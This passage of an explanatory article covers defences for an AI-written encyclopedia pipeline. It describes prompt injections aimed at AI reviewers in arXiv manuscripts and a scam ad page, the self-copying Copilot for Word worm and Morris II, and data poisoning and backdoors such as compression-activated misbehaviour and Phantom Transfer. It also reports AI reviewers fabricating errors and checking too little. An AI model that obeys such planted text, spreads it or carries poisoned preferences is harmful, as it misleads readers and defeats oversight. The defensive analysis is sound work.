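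With an open-weight model, the owner can keep the file and run it again years later, as long as a suitable GPU and the old software are available. Cankaya has written a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted every bit of one complete pass through a small Qwen model, so it may eventually remove the need to keep old GPUs.

### Comparing each token with a trusted copy

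The regenerated article doesn't have to match the original exactly if the checker can tell differences caused by rounding from real changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this, developed partly because providers make mistakes that customers cannot see. It gives the example of a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks.

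A model's random choices come from a generator whose starting number, the seed, determines all of them. The checker gives a trusted copy of the model the same seed, the original prompt and the finished text. For each position in the text, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the same preceding words. It can do this for all positions at once, which is several times faster than writing. The calculation is:

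total for a token = model's score + temperature × random number for that token

deviation = highest total − total for the published token

If the published token has the highest total, the deviation is zero. Rounding can swap the order of two tokens with nearly equal totals, which gives a small deviation. A token that the copy ranks far down gives a large one. The checker averages the deviations and compares that average with the one for texts from machines it trusts. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

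The table shows how well this worked for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters when the trusted texts were generated on two types of GPU. Each figure is the chance that a sample from a wrongly configured model has a higher average deviation than a sample from a correctly configured one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What was wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
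| Different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For the 4-bit model, the figure passes 0.999 at 300 tokens, which is less than one encyclopedia article. A completely different model should be detectable in even fewer tokens. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small change in temperature.

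The checker needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact method for turning scores into tokens, so only the company that owns a closed model can check its output this way. At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, which makes it easy to test companies that serve open-weight models, but a dishonest company could behave honestly only at that setting.

Karvonen and colleagues tried such a test on five companies that served a small Llama model. Two of the companies with large deviations used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can therefore reveal a changed template, but someone has to investigate to find the cause.

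### What a tolerance lets through

Any allowance for rounding leaves room for small attacks. With the two smaller models in the DiFR tests, the checker's copy ruled out four to six of every 10,000 honest tokens as too unlikely to choose. An article of 1,300 tokens would contain 0.5 to 0.8 of these on average. An intruder who changes "replace every 2 months" to "replace every 12 months" adds about one more, which will hardly change the article's average. A better check for this attack would list each ruled-out token that belongs to a number or a name for a person to review. The whole edition would have 5,000 to 8,000 ruled-out tokens, only some of them in numbers or names.

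Deleting the sentence about the safety recall should be easier to detect. The random numbers follow the order of the tokens, so the checker would pair every token after the deletion with the wrong number. The rest of the article would look like text from a different seed, which the test can usually detect within 100 tokens. At temperature zero there are no random numbers, so the deletion wouldn't cause this mismatch.

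Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, measured how much a tolerance concedes when a pipeline stores the embeddings that its search program compares. An attacker can leave every passage untouched and alter only the embeddings, so that the search returns the wrong passage. A checker might recompute the embeddings and accept small differences. For each question,

margin = angle to the nearest wrong passage − angle to the right passage

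where a smaller angle means a better match. The attack can succeed whenever the tolerance, also expressed as an angle, is larger than the margin. The researchers based one tolerance on the normal difference between a compressed and an uncompressed copy of the same small embedding model. It left 98 to 100 per cent of questions open to attack. On a small computer that ran a local language model, the attack cut the share of correct answers from 75 to 39 per cent.

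The two-stage pipeline has no such embeddings to protect, because its readers process every page in full. An owner who uses embeddings can discard the stored ones before each edition and recompute them from the snapshots.

### Rebuilding a compressed model file

It is hard to repeat the compression of a GGUF model file to check that the uploader changed nothing else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, at least in principle. The missing information was the software environment, for which GGUF has no field.

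The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all from an unusually open publisher. With only the published information, they succeeded once. They then supplied two missing settings:

- The first was the precision of each block of weights. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some blocks at higher precision.
- The second was a compiler option that lets a processor multiply and add in one step, with one rounding instead of two.

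With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on a standard PC processor and five on an ARM chip. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild the eighth, which came from an older version of the compression software.

Some compressed models also depend on calibration data, which measures each weight's importance. When the researchers recalculated the data for one model from the same text, they got slightly different values, and 141 of the model's 335 blocks changed. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself.

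An owner who repeats someone else's compression will often get a mismatch even if the uploader was honest. Accepting small differences would be dangerous here too. Liu and Tsai made changes to a small model that were too slight for their statistical tests to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It is simpler to download the developer's weights, compress them in-house and record every setting. In one test, turning off a compiler option made the output identical on both types of processor for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

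An exact rebuild still proves only that nobody tampered with the compression. Other researchers have prepared original weights that seem normal and misbehave only after compression. A checker who compresses those weights correctly will get the same harmful file.

### A poisoned snapshot gives the same article twice

Content pipelines have the same weakness. Suppose the published water-filter article leaves out the safety recall, and the owner regenerates the article on a second machine, using an approved copy of the prompt template and a model file that came directly from the model's developer.

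If an intruder deleted the recall from the finished draft, the regenerated article will contain it, and comparing the two will show what is missing. The same is true if someone replaced the model on the writing machine with one that omits recalls, or removed the instruction to mention them from the template.

Now suppose the article omits the recall because a single-prompt version of the pipeline followed a hidden instruction on the manufacturer's page. The second machine receives the same snapshot, follows the same instruction and writes the same article, byte for byte, including the manufacturer's false claim that the filter removes 99 per cent of lead. The perfect match makes this worse in one way, because it could easily reassure the owner.

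| Cause of the error | Does exact regeneration expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the text after the model wrote it | Yes |
| Someone swapped the model or changed the prompt template | Yes, if the second machine has clean copies |
| The approved model file already had a tampered chat template | No |
| Both machines installed the same malicious package | Probably not |
| A malicious PDF took over the extraction program | Only with a different extraction program |
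| A source page contains a hidden instruction | No |
| A source page contains a false claim | No |

The fourth and fifth rows point to a conflict. Exact comparison works best when both machines run identical software, but then they share its flaws. Different software on the second machine would make the check more independent, but it would usually round differently and so produce different text. The owner could use exact comparison for the ordinary programs and check the model with a DiFR-style test on a machine running different software.

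Repeating the run with a different seed can sometimes expose a hidden instruction. In the summarising trials described earlier, even the most susceptible models followed such instructions only 8 per cent of the time. If that were the chance on each run for the manufacturer's page, a second run with a new seed would include the recall 92 per cent of the time, while a run with the old seed would never include it. The real chance may be very different, because the 8 per cent is an average over many pages and a model may follow some instructions every time. A new seed does little to expose the false claim about lead, since any faithful summary of the page will repeat it.

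### Two articles from separate sources

To catch a false claim, the owner has to change the sources. One way is to split the twelve pages into two sets of six and have the pipeline write an article from each. A program then lists each article's claims and flags any that conflict or appear in only one article.

This resembles a defence against tampered compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even though its own source code looks clean. David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If there is no back door, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces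 from its own source code. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to escape detection.

The comparison with compilers is limited because both compilers start from the same source code and there is one correct result, while two sets of web pages can differ for legitimate reasons. If only one set includes a laboratory test, the articles will disagree about how much is known, and a person or a reviewer model has to decide whether that matters. A conflict between "removes 99 per cent of lead" and "removed 70 per cent in our test" is much more useful than a missing detail.

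Regenerating an article can also reveal omissions, for the same reason that separate readers do. If a hidden instruction on the manufacturer's page causes a recall to be left out, it affects only one of the articles, so the program will flag the recall that appears in the other.

Shared sources defeat all this. If a false claim appears on c of the twelve pages and the owner divides them at random, the chance that both sets contain it is

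1 − 2 × C(12 − c, 6) ÷ C(12, 6)

| Pages with the false claim | Chance that both sets contain it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 94% |

In the earlier example, the manufacturer's figure for lead appeared on four of the twelve pages. A random division would almost certainly put it in both articles, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The owner should therefore put all pages that depend on the same announcement into the same set, but programs that look for copies miss most reworked press releases. An attacker who knows about the method can also plant the claim on two unrelated sites and hope that the sites end up in different sets.

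Using more than two sets would make an attack harder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis mention a related family of defences, certifiably robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a few corrupted passages. If every page forms its own set and the encyclopedia accepts only claims that appear in at least three sets, an attacker with two pages cannot get a false claim published. Regulators' recall notices would again need an exception.

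The two-stage pipeline already has a separate list of claims for every page, so it can compare sources without writing a second article. A second article mainly checks whether the writer distorted or omitted a claim. It should come from a different developer's model with its own chat template, so that one tampered file cannot affect both versions. Even then, both models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites during training. Writing a second article for every entry would add only 10,000 writer calls to the 120,000 reader calls, but someone would have to resolve the disagreements. At ten minutes per entry, that would take 1,667 hours, so most publishers would probably write second articles only for subjects such as medicines and product safety.

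## Review by models and people before publication

Many software teams have a second developer read each change before release, which catches the author's mistakes and makes it harder for one dishonest person to slip something in. An encyclopedia can review its drafts the same way, but the job is harder. A code reviewer usually reads a small change to a program that has automatic tests, while the invented pipeline's first edition consists of 10,000 new articles, and no test can establish that they are true. Later editions are easier to review because a program can mark every sentence that was added, changed or removed since the previous edition, including a deleted recall notice.

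Reviewers can check whether the cited snapshot contains each claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the draft contains anything that doesn't belong, such as an unexplained link.

### Does the snapshot contain the claim?

Language models still add claims that their sources do not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent when summarising supplied documents.

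A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a snapshot, but it takes a person or a model to decide whether a claim follows from it. A standard test for models is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a particular document. More than three quarters of the claims are supported, so a model could get most of them right by accepting everything. The public leaderboard therefore uses

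balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) ÷ 2

and averages the result over the 11 datasets. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which combines three models from different companies, scored 79.5 per cent in November 2026, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. They sell the checker, but they have published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. The table compares its errors with those of one of its three models working alone.

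| Dataset | Supported claims rejected, combined | Supported claims rejected, single | Unsupported claims accepted, combined | Unsupported claims accepted, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite (WiCE) | 28.8% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 16.6% |
| Model answers based on supplied text (RAGTruth) | 15.1% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 21.1% |
| Summaries of news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 5.0% | 2.6% | 42.1% | 63.2% |
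| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 39.5% | 29.9% | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 18.1% | 10.9% | 22.8% | 33.4% |

WiCE is the closest to an encyclopedia. If each of the 10,000 articles makes 40 claims and the sources support them all, the combined checker would wrongly reject about 115,000 claims at the WiCE rate. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 3,840 hours. It would take less of reviewers' time to have the writer model reword each rejected sentence to follow its quotation more closely, and to send people only the sentences that fail again and concern subjects such as product safety.

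Most of the news summaries were accurate apart from one detail, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped, which is worrying because a careful attacker would make the same kind of change. The combined checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the single model caught 21. Much of the difference came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time.

Even a perfect checker would approve the manufacturer's false figure for lead, because the snapshot contains it. This check catches only errors introduced after the download, such as a claim the writer model made up or an intruder's edit to the draft.

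### Facts that the draft leaves out

Models are much worse at noticing missing text than wrong text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy with a single flaw, and measured how often a reviewer model gave the flawed copy the lower score. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Across eight reviewer designs, the rate was 79 to 94 per cent when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission.

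Listing the facts from the consultation first, then checking the note for each one, helped more than rewording the reviewer's instructions or taking votes. This method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 24.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the clean notes. Another detected 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

The two-stage pipeline already has such a list, because its readers record the claims on every page. For each record about a safety recall, a program can ask the reviewer model for a yes or no on whether the draft mentions that recall. This check works only if at least one reader recorded the recall.

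### Is the claim true?

A reviewer needs evidence from outside the twelve pages to judge whether a claim is true, and finding that evidence is a large part of the difficulty. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares models given documents from a simple keyword search with the same models given evidence that people had selected. The selected evidence raised the language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

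Accuracy also depends on the kind of claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model that could search a store of selected evidence. The model judged 80 per cent of claims correctly on FEVER, a dataset built from Wikipedia. On AVeriTeC, which uses claims that professional fact-checkers investigated, it scored 61 per cent on one machine and 65 per cent on another. Larger models would probably do better, but they would still depend on what the search returned.

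A new search may also return the same planted claim on other sites, so the reviewer needs evidence with a separate origin, such as a laboratory's own report on the filter. Finding such evidence for 400,000 claims would be wasteful, so the owner could reserve this check for claims that somebody would profit from or that could injure a reader.

### Links, commands and invisible characters

An ordinary program can find most things that don't belong in a draft. The pipeline already removes any link that doesn't match an approved source. A command for installing software would be out of place in an article on water filters but may belong in one on a programming language. Readers copy and run such commands, so one changed letter in a package name could make them install an attacker's package. The program can accept a command that exactly matches one on the software project's own site and hold any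 other for a person to review.

A program can similarly allow each invisible character only where the script or emoji requires it. Deleting them all would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and many emoji use some of them. All these checks should run on the exact file that will go online, because a late revision can add a link after the reviewer has finished.

### Instructions aimed at the reviewer

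A reviewer model has to compare the draft with evidence written by outsiders. If a hidden line on the manufacturer's page causes the writer model to leave out the recall, a reviewer model that receives the whole page will read the same line and may accept the omission because of it. The page's author can also include instructions meant for the reviewer.

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 of these manuscripts. Some contained only a request for a positive review, while others supplied a detailed framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because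 the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have worked just as well by telling the model to include an odd word in the review.

The paper also points out that authors could hide an instruction during review and remove it before publication. A website's owner could similarly hide an instruction in a page shortly before the pipeline downloads it and remove it afterward, although the pipeline's snapshot would preserve the evidence.

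Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam web page designed to get past automated advertisement review. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer also hid text on the page, disguised as new instructions from the system's operator, which said that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement and that any automated reviewer must approve it. Unit 42 called this the first reported attempt of its kind outside a laboratory, but knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working advertisement checker.

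Both attempts came from people whose own work was under review. The filter manufacturer's case differs slightly because its page is evidence in the review of somebody else's article. The encyclopedia's owner can therefore withhold the page, an option that an advertisement checker doesn't have.

### What the reviewer model should receive

It is safest to give the reviewer model only the draft and the quotations that a program has already matched to the snapshots, not the complete pages. A hidden paragraph in a source page that addresses reviewers then reaches the model only if a reader quoted it or the writer copied it. The pipeline can also check each claim in a separate call, where the model sees only that sentence and its quotation and must answer "supported", "contradicted" or "unclear". An instruction inside one quotation could then corrupt only that claim's verdict.

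A reviewer who sees only quotations can't tell what else the pages contained, so this design depends on the separate questions about recalls and other important records. The reviewer also needs the sentences around each quotation, since a few words can mislead out of context.

Separate calls also help because a model that decides for itself how much to check may stop too early. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller Claude model. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. In another test, 30 per cent of drafts were defective, but the researchers told the reviewer that the rate was 3 per cent. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when given the true rate. A pipeline's prompt should therefore not describe the writer as reliable, and a program should make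 sure that the reviewer checks every claim.

The reviewer's complaints need checking too. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, gave Gemini 3.0 Pro the web addresses of academic papers, each with three planted errors. The model found 50 to 60 per cent of the errors in the smaller trials but only 2.8 per cent in the largest, where it reported things that appeared in none of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel". The researchers link the drop to batch size, but the largest trial used batches of eight papers and one of the smaller trials had a batch of seven, so one extra paper is unlikely to explain it. The model may have failed to download the papers, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. In either case, the pipeline should put the draft's text in the prompt and discard any complaint about a passage that is not in the draft.

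### A second opinion from another developer

Using a reviewer model from a different developer protects against a tampered model file or chat template. It gives less protection against ordinary mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points to that rate, and about seven on a second leaderboard with 349 models. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers differed. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that today's better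 models could agree on wrong answers even more often.

Other tests point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two reviewers each miss a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses,

chance that both miss an error = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

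If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 9 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.77, that rises to 25 per cent, so the second reviewer would add very little. The 0.77 figure comes from forecasting, and the correlation in reviewing may be lower.

In one experiment, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave 11 AI systems only the altered versions. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that none of them found were all deletions.

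The results are easier to reconcile if voting and pooling are considered separately. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. An encyclopedia should therefore hold an article if any reviewer makes a specific objection, even if the others disagree. This produces more false alarms. Litvak's best system found 71 errors but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

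The owner should also test a reviewer before relying on it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the strongest systems caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 per cent of all planted errors, even in that field.

None of this helps with the false figure for lead if every reviewer receives the same quotation from the manufacturer.

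### How much human readers notice

Expert readers also miss most planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. More than 400 reviewers read each paper and found on average 2.58 to 3 of the nine errors, or about 30 per cent. Training may not help much, since *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports mixed results from attempts to improve reviewers' work.

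People can also be confident about work they have checked badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault did not trigger the automatic checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. An editor who sees a valid signature and passed checks beside an article may likewise check the article less carefully.

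Long sessions make human review less reliable. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research since 1948 showing that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch for them. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts, and accuracy fell after about 30 texts. That figure is weakly supported because the average participant judged only two. Tired participants also tended to call texts fake, so fatigue may produce false alarms as well as misses.

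Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a visual search experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 40 per cent when one image in ten did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of this effect to wandering attention. Reading an article differs from looking for a letter on a screen, but 20 contaminated articles in 10,000 would be one in 500, far rarer than the targets in either experiment.

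The owner can make errors less rare by planting some in the copies that editors review, perhaps in one of every ten articles. This also measures how many errors each editor catches. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but the effect of a reminder seems to fade quickly. The pipeline must discard every approval of a test copy so that planted errors an editor misses are not published.

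### How many articles to read

Nobody can read every article carefully. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 articles are contaminated and an editor reads 500 at random. Each contaminated article has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of reading at least one is about

1 − (1 − 500 ÷ 10,000)²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

To raise this to 95 per cent, the editor has to read about 1,400 articles. But reading a contaminated article does not mean noticing the error, so each article's 5 per cent has to be multiplied by the chance that the editor notices:

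chance of noticing at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − share read × chance of noticing)²⁰

If 20 of an edition's 10,000 articles are contaminated, an editor who notices 30 per cent of errors, like the medical reviewers, and reads 500 random articles has a 26 per cent chance of noticing any contamination. For a 95 per cent chance, the editor would have to read about 4,600 articles. An editor who notices only 10 per cent of errors would have an 88 per cent chance even after reading all 10,000.

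Doubling the chance that an editor notices a problem helps as much as doubling the number of articles read. Showing each claim beside its quotation may therefore be a better use of money than hiring a second editor.

The owner can gain more by choosing to read articles with warning signs, such as a subject where somebody profits from a false claim, a source that the public can edit, an important claim with a single origin, or an objection from a reviewer model. Suppose 1,000 articles have such signs, including 15 of the 20 contaminated ones. The table assumes that a reader spends 20 minutes on each article and notices the contamination in 30 per cent of the contaminated articles they read.

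| Articles read | Hours | Chance of reading a contaminated article | Chance of noticing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 167 | 64% | 26% |
| 1,400 at random | 467 | 95% | 58% |
| 4,600 at random | 1,533 | Over 99% | 95% |
| 500 from the high-risk group | 167 | Over 99% | 91% |
| 400 from the high-risk group, 100 from the rest | 167 | Over 99% | 86% |

If the editor spends the same 167 hours reading only high-risk articles, the chance of noticing any contamination rises from 26 to 91 per cent. The editor would still notice only two or three of the 20 contaminated articles on average, so finding one should prompt a search for others that share its source or component.

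The gain depends on the assumption that the warning signs pick out 15 of the 20 contaminated articles. If the signs were worthless, the high-risk group would contain about two of them, and the editor would do about as well as with a random sample. An editor who read only high-risk articles would never see those contaminated by an attacker who knew the signs and avoided them entirely. Reading 100 of the other 9,000 articles would give a 6.5 per cent chance of noticing such an attack. The owner can raise that chance by changing the mix of high-risk and other articles from one edition to the next without announcing it.

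## How contaminated articles spread and how they are recalled

The contaminated articles that reviewers miss go online, where people act on them, search engines list them and other companies' models read them.

### Links and commands that readers follow

In November 2024 someone asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency through the trading site pump.fun. The script sent the secret key to the user's wallet to an address run by thieves, who took about $2,500 from the wallet within 30 minutes, emptying it. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scam2Prompt* that pump.fun had no official interface for trading programs, so the thieves had posted fake documentation for one on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

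The researchers blame the models' training data for such links, so a writer model could add one to an article even if all twelve source pages were clean. They gave four models more than 265,000 programming requests based on known scam pages, and 4.2 per cent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. Ordinary requests would produce a smaller share. General safety filters caught few malicious outputs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 per cent.

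Chen and colleagues recommend checking every generated address against lists of known scams. The invented pipeline allows only links to approved sources, so it also stops scams that are not yet on a list, of which the researchers found 62. But a link can become unsafe after publication if somebody else buys the domain, so a program should keep checking the links in published articles.

The check has to cover the whole address. Microsoft (2026) found links on public web pages that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt instructing it to remember a certain company as the best one to recommend. These links lead to the assistant's real website, so a check of the domain alone would pass them.

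Commands carry a similar risk, because models sometimes invent the names of software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes how attackers register those names and wait for people to install them. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* cites research in which coding assistants invented names 85 to 100 per cent of the time on some tasks. An invented name in an encyclopedia is shown to every reader for six months, rather than to a single chatbot user. Attackers can also search the articles for packages that don't exist and register one.

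A bad command can also come from a source document. *ImportSnare* (2025) demonstrated that altered reference documentation could lead a coding assistant to recommend a malicious package. Requiring an exact match with a command on the software project's own site would catch this, but checking that the package exists would not, since the attacker has already created it.

### Instructions that copy themselves

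In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI writing assistant. His blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a downloaded market analysis as source material for a financial report. Copilot follows instructions hidden in the analysis, altering figures in the report and copying the instructions into it. When a colleague bases another report on that one, Copilot does the same to the new report, even if somebody has deleted the market analysis.

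The hidden text was small and white, but Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the user doesn't have to attach the file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's online storage. But each step of the attack needs someone to draft or edit a document with Copilot while an infected file is part of the model's input, according to The Next Web.

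Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. A new editing feature in April blocked his original wording, but a reworded attack worked within days. Microsoft upgraded the model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July, and he reproduced the attack the next day on the newer GPT-5.6. He published 144 days after his first report, without the exact wording, because no robust fix was available.

Researchers had already demonstrated self-copying instructions in Morris II, a 2024 experiment on email assistants that store incoming messages and consult them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment's test on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The experiment showed that such a worm could work, but did not show that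 one had spread on public email systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a later version that spreads between different agent programs through the files they store, without human action.

Whether such an instruction spreads depends on

new carriers per carrier = later documents that draw on it × chance that each one receives a working copy

An outbreak dies out if each carrier produces fewer than one new carrier on average. At the Morris II infection rate of one in five, an infected assistant has to write to more than five uninfected ones for the worm to grow. If each encyclopedia article served as a source for two later ones, and the writer model copied the instruction 8 per cent of the time, each contaminated article would produce an average of only 0.16 new ones. An article that served as a source for 20 others would produce 1.6. The 8 per cent comes from tests of crude instructions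 found on the web, and a purpose-built instruction would probably be copied more often.

The invented pipeline has further advantages over Word. A worm in it moves at most one step per edition, unless articles in the same edition draw on one another. A long instruction would be hard to fit into the short claim records that the writer model receives. The owner can also have the model produce plain text and let an ordinary program add all the styling. A copied instruction would then be visible on the published page, whereas a model that writes its own page code could hide it.

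Måløy argues that a model cannot safely screen documents, because it has to read an attack to judge it, and that a separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. The argument is persuasive for visible instructions, but comparing the extracted text with an image of the page would expose white text without relying on a model's judgement.

### Poison in synthetic training data

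Published articles can also end up in the training data of future models. Developers often have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which produces synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). An attacker's text has to survive that rewriting to reach the new model.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text survives rewriting by a language model. They inserted several kinds of text into web pages that had passed a developer's quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

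| Planted text | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger string, meant to set off bad behaviour later | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so it removes strange text but keeps ordinary claims. A false figure for lead removal would have a good chance of surviving. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoned data, and two of its methods did not lower average performance in any of four models. Measurements by Graf and colleagues suggest that rewriting would work much better against triggers than against false claims.

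A claim that survives may still have little effect. The same researchers trained small models on data in which one token in a thousand came from planted comparisons, such as Boeing against Airbus. The largest model's preference for the attacker's choice rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After further training on clean conversations, this fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model. The encyclopedia's 10,000 articles, at 1,300 tokens each, would make up less than one millionth of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The articles would matter most on obscure subjects, where few other pages contradict them.

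Poison can also pass from a model to the synthetic data it generates. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned an 8-billion-parameter model and had it answer ordinary questions. With standard methods, the attacker's content appeared in at most 1.1 per cent of the answers, since fewer than one question in 400 touched on the poisoned subject. When the researchers embedded the same content inside otherwise normal training examples, it appeared in up to 88 per cent of answers, although it made up only 2 per cent of the training examples.

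An encyclopedia is less protected by the rarity of questions about a poisoned subject. It covers thousands of subjects, so a model poisoned on water filters will eventually have to write about them.

Poisoned data is hardest to remove when it contains no claim. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to that subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. After GPT-4.1 was trained on the data meant to favour Ronald Reagan, it named him as its favourite 80 per cent of the time. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced this to 60 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 78 to 24 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini.

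The strength of this effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, which was 100 per cent in most of the tests. A single encyclopedia could hardly have this effect on a large developer's model. It could affect its own writer model this way if the owner trained that model on past articles, so the owner should avoid training on them.

### When the pipeline reads its own articles

An encyclopedia's errors can carry over into its next edition even if no model is trained on them, because the pipeline may retrieve the previous edition through a web search. Suppose the first edition repeats a manufacturer's false claim that a filter removes 99 per cent of lead, and two other sites rewrite the article. The search for the second edition then returns four pages with that figure, all of which trace back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has since corrected its own page, the encyclopedia's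 article and the two copies will outnumber the correction.

Models give repeated claims too much weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that they generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse this preference.

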